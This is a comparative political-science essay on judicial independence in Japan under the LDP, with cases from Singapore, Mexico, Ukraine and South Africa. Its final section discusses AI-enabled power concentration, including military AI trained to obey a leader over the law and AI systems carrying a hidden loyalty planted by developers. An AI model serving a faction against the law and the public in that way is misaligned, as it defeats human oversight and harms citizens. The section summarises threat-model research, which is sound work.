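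A ruling also does not always change anything. The Diet took more than twenty years to repeal the provision on killing a parent, though prosecutors stopped using it. Law writes that when the Nagoya High Court found in 2008 that Japanese airlifts in Iraq breached Article 9, the government publicly vowed to ignore the opinion, even though the court had given the plaintiffs no remedy. Judges who expect such a response may hold back to avoid looking powerless, even if they owe the party nothing.

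### The Sunagawa case

One of the Court's most valuable rulings for the LDP did not strike down a law. The case began in July 1957, when people protesting against the expansion of an American air base at Sunagawa, west of Tokyo, went a few metres inside the fence. Prosecutors charged seven of them under a special law that punished trespass on American bases more severely than ordinary trespass.

The Tokyo District Court acquitted them on 30 March 1959. Judge Akio Date's panel held that Article 9's ban on "war potential" covered American forces that Japan had allowed in for its own defense, so the special law protected something the constitution prohibited. The ruling was badly timed for the government, which was negotiating a new security treaty with the United States.

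Prosecutors skipped the high court and appealed to the Supreme Court, which unanimously reversed the acquittals on 16 December. It held that Article 9 applied only to forces under Japan's own command. It also held that the treaty was so political that courts should leave it to the cabinet, the Diet and the voters unless it was clearly unconstitutional. This second holding gave later judges a way to avoid ruling on defense policy.

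From 2008 onward, researchers found American diplomatic records showing that Chief Justice Kotaro Tanaka discussed the case with the US embassy while it was pending. In April 1959 he told Ambassador Douglas MacArthur II, the general's nephew, that the Court had given it priority. That summer he told another diplomat that he expected a decision in December and hoped to avoid minority opinions that might unsettle the public. By November he had given the ambassador the impression that he expected the Court to reverse the acquittals.

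These conversations were improper because the embassy represented a government with a direct interest in the outcome. It is much less clear whether they affected the ruling. Tanaka was a committed anti-communist who needed no persuading, and fourteen other justices voted the same way. In January 2024 the Tokyo District Court rejected a claim for damages over the contacts, finding too little evidence that they had made the trial unfair.

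The case is also poor evidence for Ramseyer's theory. Tanaka had been chief justice since 1950, five years before the LDP existed, and several of his colleagues had joined the Court before him. The records show that he shared the government's aims and helped it willingly, but not that any politician rewarded or punished anyone. A party with no control over judges could have received the same help.

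### Justices who agreed with the government

The simplest explanation for the Court's restraint is that LDP cabinets appointed justices who saw little wrong with LDP laws. The same party usually chose the justices and passed the laws they reviewed, whereas justices in the United States often review laws passed by the party that did not appoint them.

The strike cases support this explanation, since the Court stopped protecting strikers only after cabinets had appointed Chief Justice Ishida and several like-minded justices. Law uses this history to argue against the idea that a Japanese love of harmony, or the cautious habits of officials, kept judges from defying the government, because the Court's rulings changed with its justices while the culture stayed the same.

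Judges could agree with the government's policies without being loyal to the party, though. Several judges whom Law interviewed in 2008 readily expressed distaste for the LDP, which they considered corrupt. They still felt a duty to preserve stability and had been reluctant to obstruct the government that delivered Japan's post-war growth.

Recent rulings are evidence against a simple link between appointment by the LDP and judicial restraint. The Court struck down four laws between May 2022 and February 2026, nearly as many as in its first forty-six years, even though LDP prime ministers had chosen all of its members.

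### Vetting by the Cabinet Legislation Bureau

Japan's Cabinet Legislation Bureau, an office of legal officials attached to the cabinet, examines every government bill for conflicts with the constitution and existing statutes. If it does this well, the courts will have few unconstitutional laws to strike down.

The list of fourteen gives this explanation some support, because several of the laws never went through the Bureau's normal review. The penalty for killing a parent dated from 1907. Individual members of the Diet, not the cabinet, sponsored the eugenics law of 1948, the pharmacy rule of 1963 and the 2003 law on changing gender.

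But the Bureau cannot have caught everything. Jiji Press reports that more than 180 laws contained bars like the one on security guards until the Diet removed them together in 2019. Many of these laws must have started as government bills.

The cabinet chooses the Bureau's head, so the Bureau is also weakest as a check on the policies the cabinet cares about most. In 2013 Shinzo Abe broke with custom by appointing a diplomat from outside it. The following year the cabinet abandoned the Bureau's long-standing view that Article 9 forbade Japan to use force in defense of an ally, and LDP leaders cited the Sunagawa ruling in support. An independent court could have tested that change, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

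### Short terms, many cases and the Court's clerks

The legal scholar Jun-ichi Satoh attributes the Court's reluctance to strike down laws partly to its members' short tenures. The Court had had sixteen chief justices by 2008, about one every four years, and Satoh argues that this turnover prevented it from developing clear precedents. A justice who arrives at 64 and leaves at 70 has little time to build a majority for a new reading of the constitution.

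Workload may also matter, because Japanese justices must deal with many routine appeals, while American justices choose a small fraction of their cases for full argument. Law notes that the two supreme courts each receive roughly ten thousand cases a year, so the number alone can't explain why the American court strikes down far more laws. Japanese justices usually sit in three petty benches of five and meet as a Grand Bench of all fifteen for major constitutional questions.

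To manage these appeals, the justices rely on research judges (*chōsakan*), career judges on assignment who study each case and advise on the result. Law, introducing work by the legal scholar Masako Kamiya, points out that research judges often have more experience on the bench than the justices they serve. A former diplomat or professor on the Court may find it hard to reject their advice. Unlike the justices, research judges still have careers ahead of them, and the General Secretariat chooses their next posts.

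Law's explanation centers on the judicial bureaucracy, which supplies the Court's staff and many of its members, so its caution influences even justices who have nothing to gain from pleasing anyone. Law predicted that the Court was unlikely to use judicial review more vigorously until reforms made it less dependent on that bureaucracy. Since then, without any such reform, the Court has struck down six more laws, compared with eight in the previous sixty-four years. Clerks and short terms may still hold the total down, but neither has changed enough to explain the increase.

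Jones, in *Judicial Review In Japan*, instead emphasizes the courts' close relationship with the Ministry of Justice. Judges regularly work there, and the ministry drafts much of the country's civil and criminal law. The two family-law rulings of 2013 and 2015 fit this account well. In 1996 the ministry's advisory council had recommended equal inheritance for children born outside marriage and a 100-day wait before a woman could remarry. Conservatives in the LDP blocked both changes, but the Court later imposed them, including the 100-day period.

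However, the council had also recommended letting married couples keep separate surnames, and the Court has repeatedly refused to require that, so the ministry's view can't fully predict the Court's.

### How judges see the constitution

Matsui (2011), in *Why Is the Japanese Supreme Court So Conservative?*, believes the deepest cause of the court's deference is the judges' own reluctance to treat the constitution as ordinary law that courts must enforce. Haley (2011), in *Constitutional Adjudication in Japan*, sees the same deference more favorably. He argues that judges hesitate to overrule a statute because they assume it reflects a consensus among those who took part in making it.

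Former Chief Justice Koichi Yaguchi offered a related explanation shortly before his death in 2006, when he asked how the courts, "a second-class bureaucracy", could be expected to strike down more laws. For decades the best graduates had preferred the finance ministry or a leading company to the courts. When Law put Yaguchi's description to two justices, one called it "kind of true" and the other "half true". Judges who felt inferior to the officials who had drafted a law might well have hesitated to overturn it.

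Law is wary of explanations based on the outlook of the Japanese, because they make a choice look like a national trait. One justice told him that the Japanese regard equality as relative, which might explain why the Court has tolerated unequal electoral districts. But this tolerance also benefited the Liberal Democratic Party, which those districts kept in power.

The Supreme Court showed this deference on 18 November 2026, when the Grand Bench voted nine to six to uphold the law that bars everyone serving a prison sentence from voting. According to 日本時事新聞's *受刑者の選挙権制限、最高裁が「直ちに」違憲といえずと判断 15人中6人は違憲と意見* (2026) ("Supreme Court declines to find prisoners' voting ban 'immediately' unconstitutional; six of 15 justices disagree"), the majority accepted that the ban might need revision but upheld it partly because the Diet had never debated a bill to change it and the public had hardly discussed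 it.

That reasoning favors the governing party, which can help preserve a law by never putting it up for debate in the Diet. The six justices who disagreed said the majority had no evidence for its claims about public attitudes. One member of the majority, Michiharu Hayashi, warned that the ban would probably become unconstitutional if it continued without discussion. Prisoners are too few to threaten the LDP at the polls, so the majority's restraint is easier to explain by its view of the Court's role than by the party's interests.

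### The recent rulings against the state

In October 2023 all fifteen justices struck down the legal requirement that people be sterilised before the state recognised a change of gender. The Court held that forcing people to choose between unwanted surgery and legal recognition was an unjustified intrusion on their bodies. It had upheld the same requirement in 2019. The 2023 ruling displeased many LDP conservatives.

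The eugenics ruling of July 2024 involved far more people. The law at issue had allowed doctors to sterilise people with disabilities to prevent what it called inferior offspring. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the government acknowledged about 16,500 forced operations between 1948 and 1996, and another 8,500 with supposed consent. According to Unseen Japan, the Court's decision was unanimous.

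The main obstacle for the victims was a twenty-year limit on claims against the state. In *2022 (Ju) 1411* (2024), the Supreme Court of Japan held that the government would abuse its rights by relying on this limit. The Diet passed a compensation law within months. The ruling was costly and embarrassing for the state, but it did not block any policy the LDP still wanted, because the Diet had removed the eugenic provisions in 1996.

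The 2026 ruling on security guards also concerned a provision the Diet had already repealed. The Court refused to award the plaintiff damages, and five justices dissented on that point. Two of the three most recent rulings striking down laws therefore involved laws that were no longer in force.

### Unequal votes

Rulings on electoral districts are a harder test, because the LDP's seats depend on how the districts are drawn. If a map is unequal enough, the Court finds that the election took place in an "unconstitutional state". It holds the districts unconstitutional only if the Diet has also had a reasonable time to correct them. Even then, it can leave the result in place to avoid disruption, as it did in 1976 and 1985, and it has never annulled a national election.

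The Court nonetheless became stricter after 2010. It found the lower-house elections of 2009, 2012 and 2014 and the upper-house elections of 2010 and 2013 to be in an "unconstitutional state". In 2015, under Abe, the Diet merged four thinly populated prefectures, all LDP strongholds, into two upper-house districts. The largest disparity in the weight of votes for that house fell from 4.77:1 in 2013 to about 3.1:1 in 2016. The Diet also adopted a new formula that moved lower-house seats towards the cities, starting with the 2024 election.

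Since then the Court has accepted the lower-house map. Jiji Press' *Top Court Finds 2024 Lower House Poll Constitutional* (2025) reports that a petty bench, an unusually routine way to handle such a case, upheld a maximum gap of 2.06. Jiji Press' *Japan's Lower House Election Ruled Constitutional in All Lawsuits* (2026) reports that lawyers filed sixteen suits over a gap of up to 2.1 after the LDP's landslide in February 2026, and that the high courts had rejected them all by June.

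The Japan Times' *2022 election disparity constitutional* (2023) reports that the Supreme Court upheld a gap of 3.03 in the 2022 upper-house election, although nine of sixteen lower-court rulings had found the election unconstitutional or in an unconstitutional state. The Diet then left the system as it was, and the gap had grown to 3.13 by the July 2025 election. On 11 November 2026 the Court ruled, by ten votes to five, that the 2025 election had been in an unconstitutional state. Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Rules 2025 Election in Unconstitutional State* (2026) notes that the Court had never before made this finding about an upper-house gap below 4.

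The justices made that finding when the LDP held two-thirds of the lower house, so they evidently did not wait for the party to weaken. But they refused to annul the election, and no member lost a seat. The LDP had in any case lost its upper-house majority under the map they criticised. Changing that map would mostly hurt members from rural prefectures. Party leaders who need urban votes might not mind, much as Ramseyer and Rasmusen argued about the 1980s.

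### Rulings a dominant party can live with

These decisions show that LDP appointees do not simply do what the party wants. They are weaker evidence against Ramseyer and Rasmusen's argument, which concerns the few disputes that matter to the party's leaders. Compensation for victims of a repealed law adds almost nothing to c, the ruling party's loss from independent courts in the worked example. The Court has never annulled an election or held the armed forces unconstitutional, either of which would add a great deal to c.

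This distinction can be used to explain away any result if every ruling against the government is judged afterwards not to have mattered. One safeguard is to ask beforehand whether a ruling could lose the party seats, weaken its control of elections or stop a central policy. By that standard, the district rulings since 2011 count against the theory to some extent, because they prompted an LDP-led Diet to redraw some of the party's own safe districts. The gender and eugenics rulings provide little evidence for or against the theory.

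Like the gender ruling, a ruling allowing same-sex marriage would not change how votes become seats, and the LDP would be unlikely to lose office over it, though many of the party's conservatives oppose it. In March 2026 a petty bench sent six appeals on the issue to the Grand Bench. Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court to Issue Unified Ruling on Same-Sex Marriage* (2026) reports that five of the lower-court decisions had found the present law unconstitutional and that a ruling was expected as early as 2027. The Grand Bench had not ruled by the start of December.

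Lower-court judges have continued to rule for same-sex couples. The Straits Times' *Japan court recognises same-sex marriage of couple wed in France* (2026) reported on 4 December that a family court in Amagasaki had recognised the marriage of a Japanese-French couple after the city's mayor refused to register it. Their lawyer believed it was the first ruling of its kind. Most of these judges, unlike the justices, still have careers to protect, so researchers could later compare their postings with those of judges who upheld the marriage law.

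## Courts under party competition and under other dominant parties

Ramseyer's theory rests partly on two contrasts, because Japan's record under the LDP can't show how its judges would have behaved if the party had alternated in office with a rival. The first is with American federal judges, who work under parties that alternate in power. The second is with Japanese judges of the 1920s, who worked under parties that also alternated but could not be sure elections would continue.

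### Federal judges in the United States

An American federal trial judge normally serves in one court and one city for life, and earns the same salary as every other federal trial judge. The only reward politicians can offer such a judge is promotion to a higher court. Ramseyer and Rasmusen think this has little effect because few judges expect to be promoted, although studies disagree about whether hopes of promotion influence rulings. A president who wants to shape the courts has to do so through appointments, and so has good reason to choose young judges who will serve for decades.

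The United States fits both of Ramseyer's conditions. Americans have held national elections on schedule since 1788, even during the Civil War, and neither main party can count on winning them. *Packing State Supreme Courts* counts at least nine changes in partisan control in thirty years. It also describes a common objection to adding seats to the US Supreme Court, that the other party would add more when its turn came. The cycle would end only when one party gained lasting dominance. The same threat of retaliation holds the parties to their bargain in the worked example, and a party that expected lasting dominance would have little reason to fear it.

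However, the constitution gave federal judges life tenure before national parties existed. Alternation can at most explain why later parties kept the rule, and they may have had little choice, since the constitution is very hard to amend. Congress has weaker tools, such as setting the number of judges and deciding when their pay rises, and it has occasionally used them against particular judges. In 1802 Thomas Jefferson's party abolished judgeships that the defeated Federalists had created and filled just before leaving office. Power had just passed from one party to another for the first time, so neither party had a record of restraint that the other could rely on.

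### Japan's party cabinets, 1924 to 1932

Scholars disagree about how independent Japan's courts were before the Second World War. In 1891 a policeman named Sanzo Tsuda attacked the visiting heir to the Russian throne, and judges refused the government's demand for a death sentence. *The Courts* (Ramseyer and Rosenbluth 1995) quotes the political scientist Chalmers Johnson, who credited the case with making judicial independence legitimate in Japan. But Johnson also thought judges remained under intense pressure to protect the state's interests.

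Ramseyer and Rosenbluth argue that no government of the period kept judges independent. Pekkanen (1995) sets out their account in *Politics of Oligarchy Summary*. By law, judges had no compulsory retirement age, and the government could not transfer them against their will except to fill a vacancy. The justice minister could retire a judge only if the judge could no longer work and the full bench of a high court or the Supreme Court agreed. The oligarchs, the small group of leaders who ran Japan in the late nineteenth century, evaded these rules by paying judges to retire and by filling the top courts with supporters who would approve dismissals.

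Seven party cabinets then governed in succession between 1924 and 1932, according to *Japan and World War I*. *Democratic Backsliding and Party System in Interwar Japan* describes how the conservative Seiyukai alternated in office with its more progressive rival, called first the Kenseikai and later the Minseito. From the mid-1920s each new government replaced senior police and officials in the Home Ministry, which helped to run elections. According to Pekkanen's summary, the parties interfered less with judges because judges had a less direct effect on elections. But after Tsuyoshi Inukai of the Seiyukai became prime minister in December 1931, he made sweeping changes and took control of judges and prosecutors. Naval officers killed Inukai in May 1932, and no party leader governed again until after the war.

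Rasmusen and Ramseyer treat this as a case for their repeated-game theory, since restraint would never be reciprocated if elections ended. In the worked example, with evenly matched parties and the original numbers, restraint fails once the chance that elections survive from one period to the next drops below about 56 percent. The seven cabinets lasted about fourteen months each. If a period is one cabinet, the parties would have had to see a more than about 44 percent chance that elections would end within fourteen months.

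Politicians could plausibly have believed that in December 1931, three months after the army had seized territory in Manchuria without the cabinet's approval. They are much less likely to have believed it in 1925, when Japan had just given all adult men the vote. The timing of Inukai's changes therefore fits the theory, but the theory isn't needed to explain the earlier years. If judges had little effect on elections, the parties had little reason to interfere with them, whether or not they expected their rivals to show the same restraint. The parties also failed to restrain each other over the Home Ministry while elections still looked fairly secure. The theory can explain this only if control of the ministry was too valuable to give up.

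### How American states keep their judges

The American states provide more cases than these two contrasts, share a language and a national constitution, and have changed their rules on judges over time. *Learning about Judicial Independence* (Hanssen 2004) identifies five procedures for choosing and keeping judges that have emerged since independence, all still in use. The important distinction for Ramseyer's theory is whether judges must win partisan elections to stay in office, because a judge who needs a party's nomination every few years depends on the politicians who control it.

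Hanssen (2004), in *Is There a Politically Optimal Level of Judicial Independence?*, models how independent politicians in office would want courts to be. Independent courts make it harder for later governments to change current policies, but they may also make policy of their own. Hanssen tested the model on the judicial institutions of US states and found that those most favorable to independence were in states where party competition was tightest and the parties' platforms differed most. A wider gap between platforms corresponds to a larger b in the worked example, since a party has more to fear from losing office to rivals who want very different laws.

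Berkowitz and Clay (2007), in *Legal Origins and the Evolution of Institutions*, tested the link to competition again. They scored each state 0 in years when it used partisan elections to decide whether judges kept their posts, and 1 otherwise. Twenty states dropped partisan elections between 1910 and 1959, and fifteen more did so by 2000. They then estimated how the chance of scoring 1 varied with the balance of seats between Democrats and Republicans in the state legislature.

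When Berkowitz and Clay adjusted only for nationwide trends, states with more party competition were clearly more likely to have dropped partisan elections for judges. But when they also adjusted for population and income, the estimated effect shrank to about a fifth of its original size and was significant only at the 10 percent level. Richer and more populous states may have reformed their courts for reasons unrelated to party competition.

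Berkowitz and Clay also point to the states' legal history. Thirteen states, including Louisiana, Texas and California, once had courts that followed French, Spanish or Mexican civil law, which treats judges more as officials who enforce the state's rules than as a check on the state. From 1953 to 2000 these states had less competitive legislatures, with average competition roughly equivalent to one party holding 78 percent of the seats in both houses, compared with 70 percent elsewhere. They tended to drop partisan elections for judges only when competition was intense, while the other states often dropped them without intense competition.

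The pressure for change nearly always came from groups outside the legislatures, such as the American Bar Association and the League of Women Voters. A party with a thin majority may have been less able to resist them. That would produce the correlation Hanssen found even if no legislator was thinking about insurance.

Replacing elections with appointments also left politicians with other ways to influence judges. Between 1961 and 1999, legislatures in the former civil-law states made larger cuts to judges' discretionary budgets after the change. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg 2026) describes more recent examples. North Carolina's legislators halved the administrative budget of the state's chief justice despite an overall surplus. In Kansas, politicians repeatedly tried to change how the state selects judges and to discipline sitting justices after controversial rulings.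 Studying only formal rules would miss much of this, just as reading only Japan's constitution would miss the transfer system.

Another difficulty is that seat counts miss competition within a party, as in the one-party South. Berkowitz and Clay, in *Initial Conditions and State Legislatures*, use an index of competition that runs from 0, when one party holds every seat, to 100, when seats are evenly divided. Between 1866 and 2000 the former Confederate states averaged 28 and the northern states 64. But southern Democrats could still lose their seats to other Democrats in primary elections. A politician whose party can't lose may therefore still want protection from rivals inside it.

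### Singapore

The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed Singapore since 1959. In the 2025 election it won 87 of 97 elected seats with about 66 percent of the vote. It has never lost office, so on Ramseyer's theory it should have even less reason to keep courts independent than the LDP did.

In commercial cases, though, foreign companies trust Singapore's courts enough to bring them disputes that have no other link to the country. A special commercial court, with foreign judges among its members, has heard such cases since 2015. A small trading state gains a great deal from this reputation and loses very little when a judge rules against one company in favor of another, so c in the worked example is close to zero in these cases. Ramseyer and Rosenbluth mention a related argument that even autocrats need independent courts to make their promises credible.

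Political cases are more contentious. In the best-known example, prosecutors in the 1980s charged J. B. Jeyaretnam, an opposition member of parliament, over the handling of his party's money. Michael Khoo, a senior district judge, acquitted him of most of the charges and imposed a fine too small to remove him from parliament. The chief justice ordered retrials on two charges, and before they began, Khoo moved to the Attorney-General's office as a prosecutor. Another judge convicted Jeyaretnam, who eventually received a fine large enough to remove him from parliament.

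An official inquiry in 1986 found no evidence that the government had interfered. It reported that the chief justice had decided on the transfer in consultation with the attorney general, but it did not investigate why. Khoo's case therefore raises the same problem as Fukushima's in Japan, since a routine transfer and a punishment would look alike. At the time, one commission moved junior judges between the courts and government legal departments. The chief justice headed it, so the government's defenders could say that judges controlled the postings.

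Critics also cite the many defamation suits that PAP leaders have won against opponents. The defendants generally failed to prove that their statements were true, so a fair court might have reached the same results under Singapore's strict defamation law, which the dominant party itself writes.

Events in 1988 and 1989 are stronger evidence, because they show how the government responded when judges ruled against it on a matter it cared about. In December 1988 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that judges could examine whether the government had good grounds for detaining people without trial under its internal security law. Within two months parliament had amended the constitution and the statute to confine the courts to checking procedure. The judges kept their jobs, but the PAP had shown that it would use its majority to take away a power they had claimed. It could do so because it had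 far more than the two-thirds of seats an amendment requires. The LDP never held two-thirds of both houses between 1955 and 1993, so it could not have done the same.

More recent cases are mixed. In February 2025 a Singapore court convicted the opposition leader Pritam Singh of lying to a parliamentary committee, but it set the fine for each offence below the level that would have cost him his seat. He kept the seat at the election three months later. Like Japan's tax rulings, Singapore's commercial cases show that a secure party can allow judges to be fair where it has little at stake. Fair rulings in contract disputes are therefore little evidence of how these courts would treat a detained dissident.

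### Mexico in 1994 and 2024

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held the presidency under various names from 1929 to 2000. For most of that time its presidents dominated the Supreme Court. By 1994 the party was weakening. It had nearly lost the 1988 presidential election and had lost its first state governorship in 1989. In December 1994 the new president, Ernesto Zedillo, persuaded Congress to rebuild the Court.

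The reform replaced a bench of 26 justices with one of eleven, who served fixed, staggered terms so that no president could replace them all at once. It also allowed a third of either house of Congress to challenge a new law before the Court, which could then strike the law down for everyone. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. *Judges and Politicians* lists the political scientist Jodi Finkel among the scholars who explain Latin American court reforms as insurance. Mexico fits that explanation best, because the PRI gave large minorities access to the Court when it could soon become one itself.

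The PRI could have given itself more protection in the 1994 reform. The reform barred the use of these new challenges against election laws, which mattered most to the party's survival, until Congress lifted the bar in 1996. Striking down a law required the votes of eight of the eleven justices. The PRI also held almost three-quarters of the Senate, enough to confirm the new justices without help. Zedillo had other reasons to act. An armed uprising and two political murders had shaken confidence in the state that year, and a stronger court might have reassured voters and investors.

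Japan's LDP made no comparable change before it lost office in 1993. One possible reason is that the PRI had watched its support erode for years, while Ramseyer and Rasmusen describe the LDP's defeat as a surprise brought on by brinkmanship among its factions. A party that does not expect to lose has little reason to strengthen the courts for its own protection. This does not explain why the LDP still made no such change after it returned to power, when it knew that it could lose.

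Mexico's later history is a test in the opposite direction. Morena, a left-wing party founded by Andrés Manuel López Obrador, won the presidency in 2018. In 2023 the Supreme Court blocked two of his main projects, an overhaul of the election authorities and the transfer of a national police force to the army. In February 2024 he proposed that voters elect all federal judges, but he lacked the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. In June his party's candidate, Claudia Sheinbaum, won the presidency by more than thirty points, and Morena and its allies won two-thirds of the lower house. They were one vote short in the Senate, but an opposition senator voted for the amendment that September.

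In November 2024, seven of the Court's justices were prepared to strike down part of the amendment. A rule the PRI had written thirty years earlier required eight votes, so the amendment stood. In June 2025, with turnout of about 13 percent, voters chose a new Supreme Court of nine members and roughly half of the other federal judges. Printed voting guides, which critics attributed to Morena's supporters, had named all nine winners.

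This is broadly what Ramseyer's theory predicts of a party that has become secure. But López Obrador wanted the change before the landslide, and the election gave his party the votes to make it. Mexico in 2024 is therefore better evidence that dominance makes a party more able to control courts than that it changes what the party wants.

Morena's supporters also make the serious argument that many Mexicans considered the old judiciary corrupt and closed, and that elections make judges answer to the public. American states adopted partisan judicial elections in the nineteenth century for much the same reason, and most later abandoned them. In Mexico, lower federal judges serve nine-year terms and can run for re-election. If turnout stays low, judges who want another term will need an organised vote, which a dominant party can deliver most easily.

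### When competition makes courts weaker

Maria Popova argues that weak governments in unsettled democracies put more pressure on judges. Her argument is the most direct challenge to the idea that competition protects courts, and *Judges and Politicians* gives several reasons for it.

Court rulings can decide elections in new democracies, where parties are often little more than a leader, a few wealthy backers and perhaps a newspaper. A judge who removes the leader from the ballot or convicts the main donor of tax evasion can destroy the whole party. In a settled democracy, a government would have to prosecute hundreds of donors to do the same damage. A government needs such rulings only when the race is close.

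Pressure is also easy to apply. A weak government may be unable to pass a law against the courts, but it can delay their funds, ignore a ruling or have a tax inspector visit a judge. Officials in former communist countries were already used to telephoning judges about cases. The closer the race, the more cases seem to matter, so a dispute between two companies becomes political if one of them finances the opposition. As more judges come under pressure, each finds it harder to resist, since a judge who wrongly thinks the government will lose power may be the only one it punishes.

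Popova tested the argument on about 1,000 decisions by lower courts in Russia and Ukraine between 1998 and 2004, including disputes over candidates' right to stand and defamation suits against the press. Politics influenced the results in both countries. But contrary to insurance theory, politicians put more pressure on judges and won more favorable rulings in Ukraine, where elections were closer, than in Russia, where Vladimir Putin's government was becoming secure.

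In a comparison of two countries, other differences between them could explain the result. The smaller bias in Russia also does not necessarily mean that judges there were free to defy the government, which may have rarely put pressure on them because it had easier methods. Popova notes that before the 2007 election, Putin's government kept two liberal parties out of contention by changing the law on registering parties, so it did not have to win case after case in court. The same doubt applies to Japan, where the LDP went many years without open interference in the courts.

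Ukraine's highest court was more willing than the lower courts to rule against the government. In December 2004 it annulled a fraudulent presidential vote that the government's candidate had supposedly won. Popova groups it with the supreme courts of Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, which also sided with the opposition in the uprisings of 2003 to 2005. Close competition can thus leave a country with compliant trial judges and a supreme court that defies the government in the same year.

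Prewar Japan fits Popova's account at least as well as Ramseyer's. Inukai took control of judges and prosecutors just before a general election, in a country where governments used officials to win votes and where any election could be the last. Ramseyer's theory would explain this by the doubt about future elections, which left Inukai no reason to preserve courts that could restrain a later government. Popova's would explain it by his need to win the coming election. Both explanations could be true, and the timing is consistent with either.

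Popova expects that in settled democracies, competition will protect judges and a strong government will occasionally impose its preferences. Her evidence therefore does not contradict Ramseyer's explanation of Japan under the LDP, but it does mean that courts do not necessarily become freer just because a dominant party has started to lose.

### A dominant party with independent courts

South Africa is probably the clearest case of a dominant party that tolerated independent courts. The African National Congress (ANC) won every national election from 1994 to 2019 with at least 57 percent of the vote, before losing its majority in 2024. Yet the Constitutional Court repeatedly ruled against its governments on important matters. In 1995 it struck down measures President Nelson Mandela had taken on local elections, and Mandela publicly accepted the decision. In 2002 it ordered the government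 to provide a drug that prevents mothers from passing HIV to their babies. In 2016 it held that President Jacob Zuma had breached the constitution by refusing to repay public money spent on his private home.

Insurance explains part of this. The National Party, which had run the apartheid state, negotiated the original constitutional settlement with the ANC. It knew that it was about to lose power, so it wanted strong courts, and it got them. But that can't explain why the ANC kept them. Between 2004 and 2009 the ANC held more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house and could probably have weakened the Court by amendment.

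ANC leaders were also less secure than the party's election results suggest, because they could lose to one another. The party removed Thabo Mbeki from the presidency in 2008 and Zuma in 2018. Zuma had spent years fighting corruption charges in court before becoming president, and had reason to want judges whom Mbeki could not direct. As in the American South, politicians cared about their own chance of losing, which differed from their party's.

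The way the judiciary is organized probably mattered too. Members of the Constitutional Court serve a single term, usually of twelve years, and a commission that includes judges, lawyers and politicians draws up the list of candidates. No office moves them around the country or decides their next promotion, so a government that wanted to punish them would have to do it openly.

In the worked example, a party that is certain to win every future election has a p of 1. Controlling the courts gains it 1 in every period, and with d at 0.9 those gains are worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, today. Even this party would leave the judges alone if openly attacking them would cause a one-off loss of more than 10, perhaps through protests or a split in the party. A career judiciary like Japan's lets a secure party reward and punish judges with much smaller losses, because a quiet transfer causes almost none.

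Judges themselves can also make attacks on the courts riskier for politicians. *Judges and Politicians* describes research by the political scientist Jennifer Widner on Francis Nyalali, chief justice of Tanzania from 1977 to 2000, who tried to build public support for the courts so that interfering with them would hurt politicians. One party has governed Tanzania since independence, so Nyalali could not rely on its fear of losing elections. Popova doubts that such efforts explain much in general. She argues that most judges would like to be independent, so if their efforts were enough, independent courts would be common.

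### What a few countries can establish

Ramseyer and Rasmusen would have preferred to test their theory with statistics from many countries, but nobody had collected the necessary data outside the United States, so they studied Japan in depth. They could not rely on official statements instead, because every modern government says it favors independent judges and none gathers figures that might show otherwise.

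Countries chosen as illustrations are weak evidence for how often a theory holds. Ramseyer already knew how judges had fared in the United States and Japan when he proposed his two conditions, so he was explaining known outcomes rather than making a prediction that could have failed. Hindsight also affects how scholars describe each case. They call Japan's elections of the 1920s insecure partly because they know that party government ended in 1932.

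A few cases can still disprove a claim about what always happens, though not one about what usually happens. South Africa shows that a party can win six elections in a row by large margins without subduing the courts, and Ukraine shows that close elections do not guarantee independent judges.

Changes within one country are more informative than differences between countries, because much of the country's history and legal tradition stays the same. Mexico is therefore the most useful foreign case. Its governing party strengthened the Supreme Court when it was losing its hold on power, and a later governing party replaced the justices when it had enough votes to do so. Japan fits this pattern less well, since its courts kept their structure after the change of government in 1993.

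Studies with larger samples have not settled the question. Boston and colleagues studied many democracies and found more independent courts where more parties divided the legislature and where more seats changed hands. Electoral volatility, their measure for insurance theory, did not reliably predict independence. They do not treat this as evidence against the theory. Volatility is a rough measure of a government's fear of defeat, because votes can shift between opposition parties while the same party stays in office. Epperly and Zeng, who also measured what leaders stood to lose, did find the expected relationship. Neither study could measure how likely leaders thought defeat was.

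## How far the argument applies to a secure controller of transformative AI

Every ruler in these comparisons could still lose power to voters, party rivals or soldiers. Some researchers now ask whether a ruler could escape all of these dangers with transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy and the state about as much as the industrial revolution did. A secure controller would be a person or group that commanded such AI and expected never to lose command of it. No such controller exists, and researchers on the subject have written little about judges, so applying Ramseyer's theory to one is an inference from Japan.

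### How AI might make a ruler secure

Even a dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials willing to follow orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could end this dependence, because a dictator could build an army and police force of robots and drones that always obeyed. It cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on whether a small group could use AI to seize power.

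*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several ways this could happen. A government might train military AI to obey its leader instead of the law. A developer might give AI systems a hidden loyalty that survives into later versions and eventually reaches the armed forces. A country with much better hacking tools might take over another's military systems.

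A ruler could also become secure without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their citizens largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and funded most of the budget, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens. The paper compares this to oil-funded states, which depend less on taxing their people. *Position* (2026), which favors taxing AI, makes the same comparison and calls for governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive. The comparison understates the possible change, since oil-rich rulers still have to keep their armies loyal.

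There are good reasons to doubt that AI would make anyone this safe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A society whose institutions were failing might not be able to keep building better AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. The threat of punishment does not work on machines as it does on people, so a regime could not count on their loyalty. It would also face many citizens who had lost their jobs.

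These objections are about whether a controller would really be secure. But Ramseyer's theory is about what rulers expect, so a controller who wrongly felt secure would have the same motives as one who really was.

### Tenure based on votes and tenure based on capability

The LDP stayed in office by winning elections, so it had to give voters much of what they wanted. Ramseyer and Rasmusen's defense of managed judges relies on this. A secure controller would stay in power because of what its AI could do, whether or not most people approved, so that defense would not apply to its courts.

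The controller would also meet neither of Ramseyer's conditions, while the LDP met one. The LDP did not expect to lose elections, but it did expect them to continue. Its opponents could at least hope for a turn in office, whereas a secure controller's opponents might never get one.

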